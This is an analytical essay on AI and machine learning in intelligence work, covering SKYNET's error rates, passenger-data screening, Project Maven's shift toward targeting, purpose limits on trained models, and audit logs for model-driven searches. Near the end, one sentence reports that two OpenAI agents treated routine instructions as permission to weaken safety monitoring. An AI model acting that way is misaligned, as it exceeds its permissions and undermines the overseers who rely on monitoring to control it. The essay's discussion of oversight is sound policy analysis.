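How the list is used matters more than any improvement in the model. A list of 500 phones that includes 21 known targets might be worth having if analysts use it to decide which phones to look into. Using the same list, with the same error rates, to decide whom to kill would be indefensible.

### Air passengers

European governments publish figures on a much larger system, the EU's checks of air passengers' booking records against databases and written patterns. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) reports that the automated check picked out 0.59% of passengers in 2019. Staff reviewed these matches and rejected about four in five, passing on 0.11% of all passengers to the police or another authority. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%.

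These percentages do not show whether the system is well targeted, because they do not include how many of the people passed on were terrorists or serious criminals. The Commission takes them as evidence of good targeting, since the system leaves the vast majority of travellers alone, but a tool that flagged 0.59% of passengers at random would do the same.

Germany publishes more detail. The table combines the government's answers to parliament for 2024 and 2025, from the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). Frequent flyers count more than once.

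| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 (42%) | 100,406 (41%) |
| Arrests | 1,525 | 1,556 |

Even a simple comparison with a list of known people and objects produced more wrong or unusable matches than good ones. The Commission gives the example of a passenger who has the same name as someone in a database. Staff can usually identify such a false match by checking other details.

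About three quarters of the cases passed on in 2025 concerned objects, presumably mostly lost or stolen travel documents. In another 12,819 cases, which include the arrests, officers found the passenger and confirmed they had the right person. The government has no more detailed statistics on the types of alert, so nobody can work out how many of these people were suspected of terrorism.

Pattern matching, the part that resembles SKYNET, produced under 2% of the cases in 2025. Even if all of the 4,615 cases were mistakes, the false positive rate would be only about 26 in a million, lower than SKYNET's best figure. Narrow written patterns can evidently keep false flags rare. But a pattern can be so narrow that it misses nearly everyone it is meant to find, and the government gives neither the recall nor the share of pattern matches that were upheld on review.

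The Commission gives some examples of success. In one, a pattern pointed to a passenger who might be travelling to a terrorist training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that the person belonged to a violent extremist organisation. In another, officials wrote a pattern after arresting several drug smugglers, and it led them to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin. These cases show that patterns can find people the authorities did not already know about, though national authorities chose the examples and had little reason to include failures.

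### Too few examples, and opponents who adapt

A bank that trains a model to detect card fraud gets a steady supply of new examples, because customers report payments they did not make. Terrorist attacks are much rarer, and the perpetrators are often never identified. Yee (2024), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, notes that the perpetrators are unknown for nearly half of the attacks from 2002 to 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which many researchers use to train models. A model of what attackers are like can learn only from the identified perpetrators, who may differ from the others.

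A model trained on few examples with many measurements also finds patterns that are coincidences. The SKYNET slides mention 80 features of phone behaviour. If each were a yes-or-no trait that half the population shared, all seven courier phones would match on about one of the 80 by chance. A better algorithm can reduce this problem, but it can't provide more examples of couriers.

Adversaries also change their behaviour to avoid detection. In a 2010 letter quoted by The Intercept, bin Laden warned that someone might be monitoring journalists, Zaidan in particular, by satellite, or might hide a tracking chip in their belongings. Smugglers change their routes, and the Commission expects staff to notice quickly and rewrite the patterns. Of the 83 patterns Germany was using in October 2025, about half had been running for less than six months. Criminals may have changed how they travel, or officials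 may simply have been adding new patterns.

Adaptation is especially damaging because only the guilty have a reason to adapt. Suppose half of the 100 plotters among the 5,000 leads learn to avoid the signs the tool detects. Recall falls from 90% to 45%, but the tool still flags the same 245 innocent people, so precision drops from 27% to about 16%. The agency might not notice for a long time. If it tests the tool on old cases, it will still measure a recall of 90%, because those cases don't include the plotters who have adapted.

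Hiding also makes it harder for plotters to operate. A courier who stops travelling, for example, is of little use. Someone who doesn't know which of 80 features matter cannot easily avoid them all, so keeping a tool's methods secret helps the agency. But retraining the tool requires new examples, and these come mostly from people the agency caught, who may have adapted least.

### Whether "terrorist" can be a label

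Someone also has to decide who counts as a terrorist before a model can learn from labelled examples. Yee, a philosopher of science, argues that the definitions behind current models are hard to justify, for three reasons.

Terrorism may not be a single phenomenon. Yee cites a review of more than 100 definitions, which found that they had at most violence in common. Agencies of the same government sometimes use different definitions, and a 2014 Saudi law counted calls for atheism as terrorism. Calling an act terrorism usually involves a political judgement about whether the violence was legitimate, and when analysts label the training data, their judgements become part of the model.

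Models should also agree with other sound measures of the same thing, and Yee argues that they often do not. Yee compares two studies of attacks in overlapping groups of countries. The first predicted the type of weapon with 95% accuracy, while the second had a false positive rate as high as 21%. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because the second study had a different task, predicting where attacks would happen. A better example in the same article is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where state forces killed civilians nearly twice as often as other groups did. A model will give very different results there depending on whether its definition of terrorism includes governments.

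The meaning of "terrorism" also changes over time. In revolutionary France, it referred to violence by the state. A model trained on that usage would miss most of what people now call terrorism. Yee thinks smaller shifts can happen within a few years, so a model might keep measuring something its users no longer mean by the word.

Yee concludes that agencies should use machine learning at most to identify particular people they already know to be terrorists, and not to find unknown members of a general class or predict attacks. Recognising bin Laden's face or voice doesn't require a theory of terrorism. By this standard, matching passengers against a list of wanted people could be acceptable, but SKYNET was not. Yee mistakenly describes SKYNET's base rate as high. Couriers were extremely rare, which strengthens the case against the programme.

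The argument is strongest against models that try to detect "terrorists" in general. SKYNET had a narrower target, couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders, and people who disagree about what terrorism is could still agree on who those couriers are. Yee allows that a definition can hold in a specific legal and political setting, so most of these objections might not apply to a model that looked for people buying the ingredients of one type of bomb.

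But narrowing the label leaves fewer examples. The NSA had a fairly clear definition but only seven phones as examples. When it wanted more data, it added phones from reports that contained the word "courier", some of which may have belonged to people with no link to al-Qaeda's leaders. Agencies will often have to choose between a few reliable examples and a larger but unreliable set.

### What defenders of the tools can answer

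Defenders can say that low precision is harmless if flags only decide which files an analyst opens first. NSA analysts did need such help. The Intercept's *GHOSTMACHINE* (2014), another set of leaked slides from June 2012, describes lists of 50 to more than 10,000 possible leads, which left analysts with too many to examine by hand. The agency's solution was to ask the same yes-or-no questions about each lead's behaviour and rank the leads by the combined answers. It planned to do this with leads about the London Olympics that summer.

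This is a good reply when the people in the queue are already leads. In the invented case, an analyst who opened the 5,000 files in random order would find a plotter in one file out of 50, and the tool raises that rate to about one in four. The reply is much weaker when the tool creates the queue by screening everyone. At two hours per file, checking the 10,090 flagged people would occupy about twelve analysts for a year, and the agency would have looked into the lives of 10,000 innocent people who had given it no reason to.

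Comparisons with chance can hide this difference. The NSA calculated that SKYNET's top 100 contained 46 times as many phones already under surveillance as a random 100 would. In the invented cases, the tool does about 13 times as well as chance when it ranks leads and almost 900 times as well when it screens everyone, but only the ranking produces a usable list.

Another reply is that several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose 80% of plotters and 10% of innocent people show each signal, and the signals are independent of each other. If the tool flags only people who show three signals, it finds about 51 of the 100 plotters. Among the 5,000 leads it also flags about five innocent people, so its precision is about 91%. Among 10 million people it flags 10,000 innocent ones. If it required six such signals, it would find 26 plotters in the whole population and flag only about ten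 innocent people, so the arithmetic does not rule out screening everyone.

Six independent signals are hard to find. Zaidan's travel, calls and contacts probably all looked suspicious because he reported on al-Qaeda. A smuggler or a long-distance driver might also show several of the signals. For people like these, a fourth or fifth signal adds very little information, and they are the most likely to reach the top of the list.

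One reply is that SKYNET analysed only how people used their phones, whereas recent models can also process what they write. A language model with access to Zaidan's messages might have identified him as a reporter arranging interviews. Message content should distinguish many harmless people from dangerous ones who travel and call in the same way. It does not help with plotters who say little or use encryption the agency cannot break, and someone must still define what the model should flag. Processing everyone's messages is also far more intrusive than analysing their call records.

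The figures above cannot show whether content has improved results enough, which would have to be tested. The SKYNET slides are from 2012 and concern call records. The German figures for 2025 are recent, but booking records contain little text, and the EU court's ruling on passenger data bars self-learning systems from this kind of check. The share of German cases that survived review barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Pattern matches fell by about a third while passenger numbers rose, which could mean that the patterns became more precise or that they missed more people.

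In the invented case, an agency that wanted to screen the whole population with a language model would need to show that the model's false positive rate was about nine in a million. To be reasonably confident of that, it would have to run the model on roughly 330,000 people known to be innocent without any false flags. The test is much easier for the 5,000 existing leads. If reading content cut the false positive rate from 5% to 2.5%, precision would rise from 27% to 42%, and the agency could check that improvement on closed cases in which investigators had established who was a plotter.

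## Whether a fixed purpose lasts

A successful test on 5,000 existing leads would justify using a tool to rank those leads, but not to screen ten million people. The test therefore protects people only while the agency uses the tool for the purpose it tested. Staff have good reasons to find new uses for a tool that works, many newer models have no single function, and secrecy can hide a change of use from anyone who might object.

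### How Project Maven moved from labelling to targeting

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or dataset to purposes other than the one that justified it. Public documents and news reports show most of the steps in the case of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme.

In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team under the undersecretary for intelligence to bring AI into military intelligence. Its first project, Breaking Defense (2017) reported, was software to sort video from surveillance drones. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, explains in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) that analysts were spending 80% of their time on mundane tasks and that he wanted to give them that time back. The Department of Defense announced that the software would first learn to identify 38 classes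 of objects, mainly for the fight against Islamic State. An analyst could check a label such as "vehicle" by looking at the picture.

The Department of Defense's budget request for 2020 still described Maven as a way to process video from tactical drones. A year later, the department wanted to use it on video from higher-flying aircraft and on quite different material, including captured enemy documents, infrared readings and publicly available information. The department put this change in a budget request, so Congress could have objected.

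In 2023 Maven moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images of the Earth. Its supplier, Palantir, says in a press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) that Maven provides the AI for a project to connect command systems across the armed forces. According to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*, the Pentagon credits Maven with targeting support for American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024.

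In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make Palantir's Maven Smart System a formal programme with stable funding. He promised troops the latest tools to "detect, deter, and dominate our adversaries", according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command already used the platform. It was in wide use against Iran, with Anthropic's Claude built in, according to Bloomberg (2026). In April, DefenseScoop reported that Cameron Stanley, whose AI office was taking over Maven's administration, said the Pentagon had gone from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action to now actioning that target", all in one system.

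Work approved the labelling of video, and Feinberg approved the platform's formal status. None of these accounts names an official who approved the most important change, from identifying what is in a picture to proposing what to do about it. Presumably one person approved it or several approved parts of it, but the decisions on public record mostly concern money and which office runs the programme.

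Maven's function has changed, and its mistakes can now do more harm. Defenders of the programme could still fairly deny that this is function creep, because the mission has hardly changed. Maven always belonged to the armed forces, its founders hoped for better results on the battlefield, and finding a vehicle is of little use unless someone acts on it. But in 2017 a wrong label might have wasted a minute of an analyst's time, whereas a wrong label that leads to a proposed strike can kill someone. According to Bloomberg, Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability in his memo. The department may already have had some, but it should have settled them before the system supported any strikes.

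### Purpose limits on trained models

Maven's managers widened a single programme. A model can also take on a new purpose elsewhere, because it is a file that its owner can copy or sell. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that European law does little to control this.

In their example, a hospital research group trains a model to predict depression and anxiety from voice recordings of psychiatric patients who volunteered because they want to improve treatment. The group then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who call its hotline. If the model's weights contain no personal data, data protection law does not stop the sale. The law covers the insurer's use of the model on a particular caller, but callers may have to consent if they want insurance. The insurer could also obtain the anonymised training data and build its own model.

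The people at risk are mostly callers who never gave the hospital anything, so the patients' rights over their own data cannot protect them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want to extend purpose limitation in two ways:

- Developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected the training data.
- Anyone who trained a model on an existing dataset would have to establish why someone first collected it, even if it was now anonymous, and keep to that purpose.

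Developers would also have to assess a model's possible uses before training it, including uses they did not intend, and register the model in a public database if any were high-risk. A regulator could stop them from publishing the weights and require "hosted access" instead, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without copying it. Under the EU's AI Act, a new purpose can trigger a new assessment. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the Act does not treat the transfer of a model as a risk, or require the new purpose to match the purpose for which the data was collected.

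EU law could not impose these rules on intelligence services, but a national legislature could. They would help with a problem in Britain, where an agency may authorise an archive for training only and then use the resulting model for something else. Under the proposal, the archive's purpose would also apply to the model trained on it.

That purpose would have to be specific, though. "Psychiatric care" clearly excludes selling insurance, while "national security" excludes almost nothing an intelligence service might want to do. But if the purpose were so narrow that a service could use its arms-smuggling model only against arms smugglers, it would have to train another model to look for bomb plots, perhaps by processing the messages of many more innocent people. The German test for reusing police data might work better. It would let the service reuse the model to look for bomb plots if it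 could lawfully have collected the same training data for that purpose by equally intrusive means.

American agencies already have rules for some trained models, but Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that these rules make no sense. Guidance issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November 2024 sensibly does not treat buying a commercial model as collecting all its training data. But if an agency trains the model further on data about Americans, it must follow its usual rules on searching, keeping and sharing that data. Feldman objects that those rules suit a database, where staff can find and delete a record, whereas a model contains no records, only weights that the data have changed. Cautious agencies may therefore stop adapting models and rely on commercial ones that they cannot inspect.

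Feldman acknowledges that models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. He thinks agencies can manage this by adding noise during training, filtering outputs and testing for leaks, and he proposes exempting models with verifiable privacy protections. His argument is convincing about deletion, but it does not count against limits on what a model may be used for, because an agency can forbid its staff to use a model for immigration enforcement without finding any records inside it.

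The duty to trace data back to its original purpose is harder to meet. A large language model learns from text that millions of people wrote for many different reasons. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's second rule, if applied strictly, would exclude most of the models that agencies now buy.

### Models with no single function

In his 2021 thesis, Robbins addressed the objection that an envelope would rule out general AI, meaning a machine that can do many different tasks, accept unlimited inputs and produce many kinds of output. He agreed that it would, but did not consider this a loss because such machines were "not even on the horizon", and he compared discussing them to debating the ethics of eating unicorn meat.

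That reply no longer works, because the Pentagon's half a million agents run on general-purpose models. An ordinary chatbot is already hard to envelop because its inputs and outputs are so varied, although it is debatable how close current models are to the machines Robbins partly had in mind, which outperform people at almost everything. Under his principle, agencies could not now give a language model free access to their data, or would at least need a separate envelope for each job.

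Robbins had a better answer to a second objection, which he found difficult. Many systems combine several algorithms, so it is unclear which machine needs the envelope. He proposed assessing both the parts and the whole. A camera that counts the people inside a driverless car is harmless by itself, but how the entire car steers and brakes affects passengers and pedestrians. This approach suits Maven well. The thesis even suggests using an algorithm to find groups of armed people as possible targets, because a person could check the picture. The software that turns such a finding into a proposed strike would need its own assessment.

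If a model has no fixed function, an agency can still set limits for each place staff use it, each dataset it can open, or each request. The table gives invented examples.

| Limit on | Example | How a new purpose could get through |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment | The translators' copy can open only the messages in their queue | A translator asks which sender seems most dangerous |
| The dataset | The model can open the smuggling intercepts only for smuggling cases | An analyst pastes its summary into another file |
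| The query | The analyst records a reason before each request | One request leads to hundreds of searches |

How an agency connects a model to its data affects which limits it can enforce. Feldman distinguishes training a model on documents from letting it look them up while it answers. Looking them up leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the documents in a database, where ordinary access controls can still block a request. An agency that wants to limit a model's use of sensitive files should therefore usually prefer lookup to training.

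### When a prompt replaces a query

American rules on intelligence data depend heavily on the individual query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, summarises the standard for raw data collected under Section 702. Before searching it, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad and record a justification based on facts.

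Automation has already changed what counts as a query. In 2023 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA exclude "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing includes any action that a machine starts in order to identify, label or organise the data, if the action does not show the data to a person or use it for analysis. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that mines material as soon as it arrives. An analyst must choose to include the system in a search, and the system returns only information related to the search terms.

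The court reasoned that privacy is at stake when someone inspects or uses information, and that sorting it by machine beforehand intrudes very little. The article broadly agrees, and proposes stricter legal scrutiny for any automated step that by itself makes private information visible to others. Under this approach, a person must still start and justify each query.

This draws a clear line, but software may have labelled millions of messages by topic before anyone crosses it, so that the analyst's query only collects the results. The labels "shipping" and "weapons" may do little harm, but a label such as "possible extremist" would be an evaluative output produced before anyone gave a reason for suspicion. The court might well treat producing that label as analysis, not processing.

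Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models on data that agencies collect under Executive Order 12333 erodes the rules meant to protect Americans whose messages end up in the data. The order mainly governs surveillance abroad, and no judge supervises the collection. The rules include the requirement to have a proper purpose for a search, and minimisation, which means deleting or masking Americans' details that analysts do not need.

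An invented example shows how both rules could weaken. An analyst who searches for an arms broker's phone number can give a reason that concerns the broker. If the analyst instead asks a model, "Who seems to be helping these smugglers, and how do they know each other?", the reason "arms smuggling" is true but concerns nobody in particular. To answer, the model may compare the messages of everyone in the data. It might name an American who sold a van to the broker's cousin, although no analyst would have had grounds to search for that person. Masking the name may not hide the person's identity if the answer also mentions "the only van dealer" in a small town.

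The campaign group Restore the Fourth warns that a prompt might not have to be logged and justified as a formal query does. For Section 702 data, the court's reasoning suggests that it would, since the court treats everything from the search terms to the retrieval of a message as one query, even if a machine does the retrieving. But a prompt that sets off 400 searches might then need only one justification. A supplier's terms might not prevent this. Restore the Fourth cites a report that Anthropic, despite its ban on mass surveillance of Americans, was willing to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

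AI agents add another difficulty because their searches may go beyond what the analyst intended. In October 2026, ABC News cited an OpenAI report that two of the company's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### Who can check how agencies use a model

A purpose can change without public notice, so enforcing it depends on people with access to secret records. The table shows what each group can normally see.

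| Who checks | What they can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with security clearance | Classified records, including search logs | They struggle to find uses that nobody recorded |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Agencies' procedures and the breaches the government reports | It does not approve each search, and has no role in most surveillance abroad |
| Ordinary courts | Evidence in a particular case | Most people never learn that an agency searched for them |
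| Legislative committees | Secret briefings and reports | They depend largely on what agencies tell them |
| The public | Redacted rulings, inventories and leaks | They often cannot tell what a tool does |

These groups can disagree even when they have the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a federal district court's ruling that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 material for information about an American. The surveillance court has consistently held that no warrant is needed. The district court could consider the question only because a defendant could challenge the search. If a model flagged someone and an analyst then quietly dismissed the flag, that person would have no case in which to raise a challenge.

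Public inventories help least with intelligence work, which the Department of Homeland Security's inventory does not cover. For other tools, it lists the function but not how often staff use the tool or on whom. Court rulings have gaps too. The government redacted the details of the NSA and CIA systems, so lawyers debating whether the systems are constitutional have to guess what they do. The Texas Law Review article argues that they probably resemble a search engine with a language model, but this is an inference.

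### What the public needs to know

Robbins and the philosopher Adam Henschke discuss this problem in a chapter of Robbins's thesis. They argue that bulk data creates an "informational deficit", in which the state learns much more about its citizens while citizens learn no more about the state. A democratic government is supposed to represent its citizens' will, but citizens cannot withdraw their support if they do not know what it does in their name.

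Robbins and Henschke want two things from an intelligence system. The first, which they call ensurance, is that the system cannot help the state become authoritarian. They give the surveillance court as an example of how citizens' representatives can provide some of this in secret. The second, assurance, is that citizens know they are safe from this. Secret oversight cannot provide assurance, however good it is. Robbins and Henschke cite a Pew poll as evidence that a quarter of Americans had changed how they used technology because of government surveillance. Surveillance may also lead people to avoid lawful political activity, even if strict rules protect them, because they do not know about the rules.

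They value transparency only as a means to representation, and publishing everything would harm the security that citizens also want, so they do not demand full disclosure. They ask for systems that let auditors check whether citizens' data has been collected by accident, and for general reports on how well the systems prevent terrorism. Governments should also publish a policy that stops opaque algorithms from making moral decisions, and may need to explain how they choose and redact what they release.

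Agencies have a serious case for secrecy. If smugglers knew that a model had learned only from English and Arabic messages, they could switch to another language. Foreign partners and companies may also share less if they expect disclosure.

As with Britain's secret list of purposes, these are weaker reasons for hiding how many times an agency has approved a new use, or general rules such as the kinds of decision a model may influence. Agencies also disclose AI work when it suits them. Privacy International observes that they are sometimes eager to signal that they use AI, but careful not to reveal how. ODNI took a similar approach to searches for Americans in *The Value of U.S. Person Queries of FISA Section 702*, an official leaflet which credits the searches with helping to prevent cyber attacks. Those successes may well be real, but readers also need to know about the failures.

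Openness is of limited use because many voters and legislators do not understand the technology, as Robbins and Henschke partly acknowledge. An agency could meet a duty to publish by reporting that it had "expanded the use of AI-enabled retrieval", but almost nobody would understand what had changed. It would be much more useful to report that "analysts may now ask the model to suggest new suspects", and this would not reveal any targets.

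### Which remedies have worked

The most direct remedy is to require approval for each change of use. The surveillance court's review of the NSA and CIA systems shows that this is possible even for secret tools. The court examined the changes and explained its reasons, which is how the public knows about them. But it approved both, so these cases cannot show whether its review prevented anything harmful.

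Nobody could approve every prompt in this way. An agency could instead require a new decision when a system starts to produce a new kind of output, covers a new group of people or can lead to more serious consequences for them. Maven would have needed a new decision when it began to take in publicly available information and another when its labels first supported strikes, but not for routine improvements to how it recognized vehicles.

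Expiry dates have a mixed record. Section 702 is the only surveillance power in its statute that expires, and Congress has used past renewals to add safeguards, including some aimed at the FBI. In the spring of 2026, Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* called the coming deadline an unusual opportunity to examine how agencies use the law. Congress then missed the deadline, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* argued that legislators could consider reforms without time pressure, because surveillance continues for now under the court's existing approvals.

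An expiry date can force legislators to vote on renewing a power, but it is doubtful that they will examine how its use has changed. In December, *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (Ball, 2026) reported that a renewal of at least 18 months might go into one of several huge bills, with little scrutiny. For a model, it might be better to have the approval lapse unless the agency shows what staff actually used the model for.

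The best evidence for logs and audits comes from the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. According to the encyclopedia entry *FBI Section 702 query violations*, staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, or roughly 350 a day. They searched for protesters, journalists, political donors and members of Congress. The searches did not require AI, and the database's function never changed, but staff used it for purposes that the rules did not allow.

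The FBI then changed its internal arrangements, Congress amended the law and the court approved new procedures. The court has also pressed agencies to keep better records. According to Lawfare, it objected that their procedures did not require staff to document why a search for an American met the legal standard. In *Review and Reform*, testimony to a Senate committee in January 2026, Klein (2026) cited a finding by the Justice Department's inspector general that the FBI had carried out its reforms and substantially reduced improper searches.

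This is evidence that outside scrutiny and better records can make staff keep to a fixed purpose, although several changes came at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. In testimony to the same hearing, Goitein (2026) accepted that violations had fallen but pointed out that the FBI had neither tracked nor audited one of its search methods, so the true number is unknown.

The same gap could easily arise with language models. If an agency logs only the analyst's prompt, an auditor sees one question about arms smuggling and none of the 400 searches the model ran in response. The log would need to record each search, whose data the model opened and what it showed the analyst. Auditors could then sample the answers and check whether the people named in them had any connection to the stated purpose. They would probably need software to review the records, and someone would have to check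 that software too.
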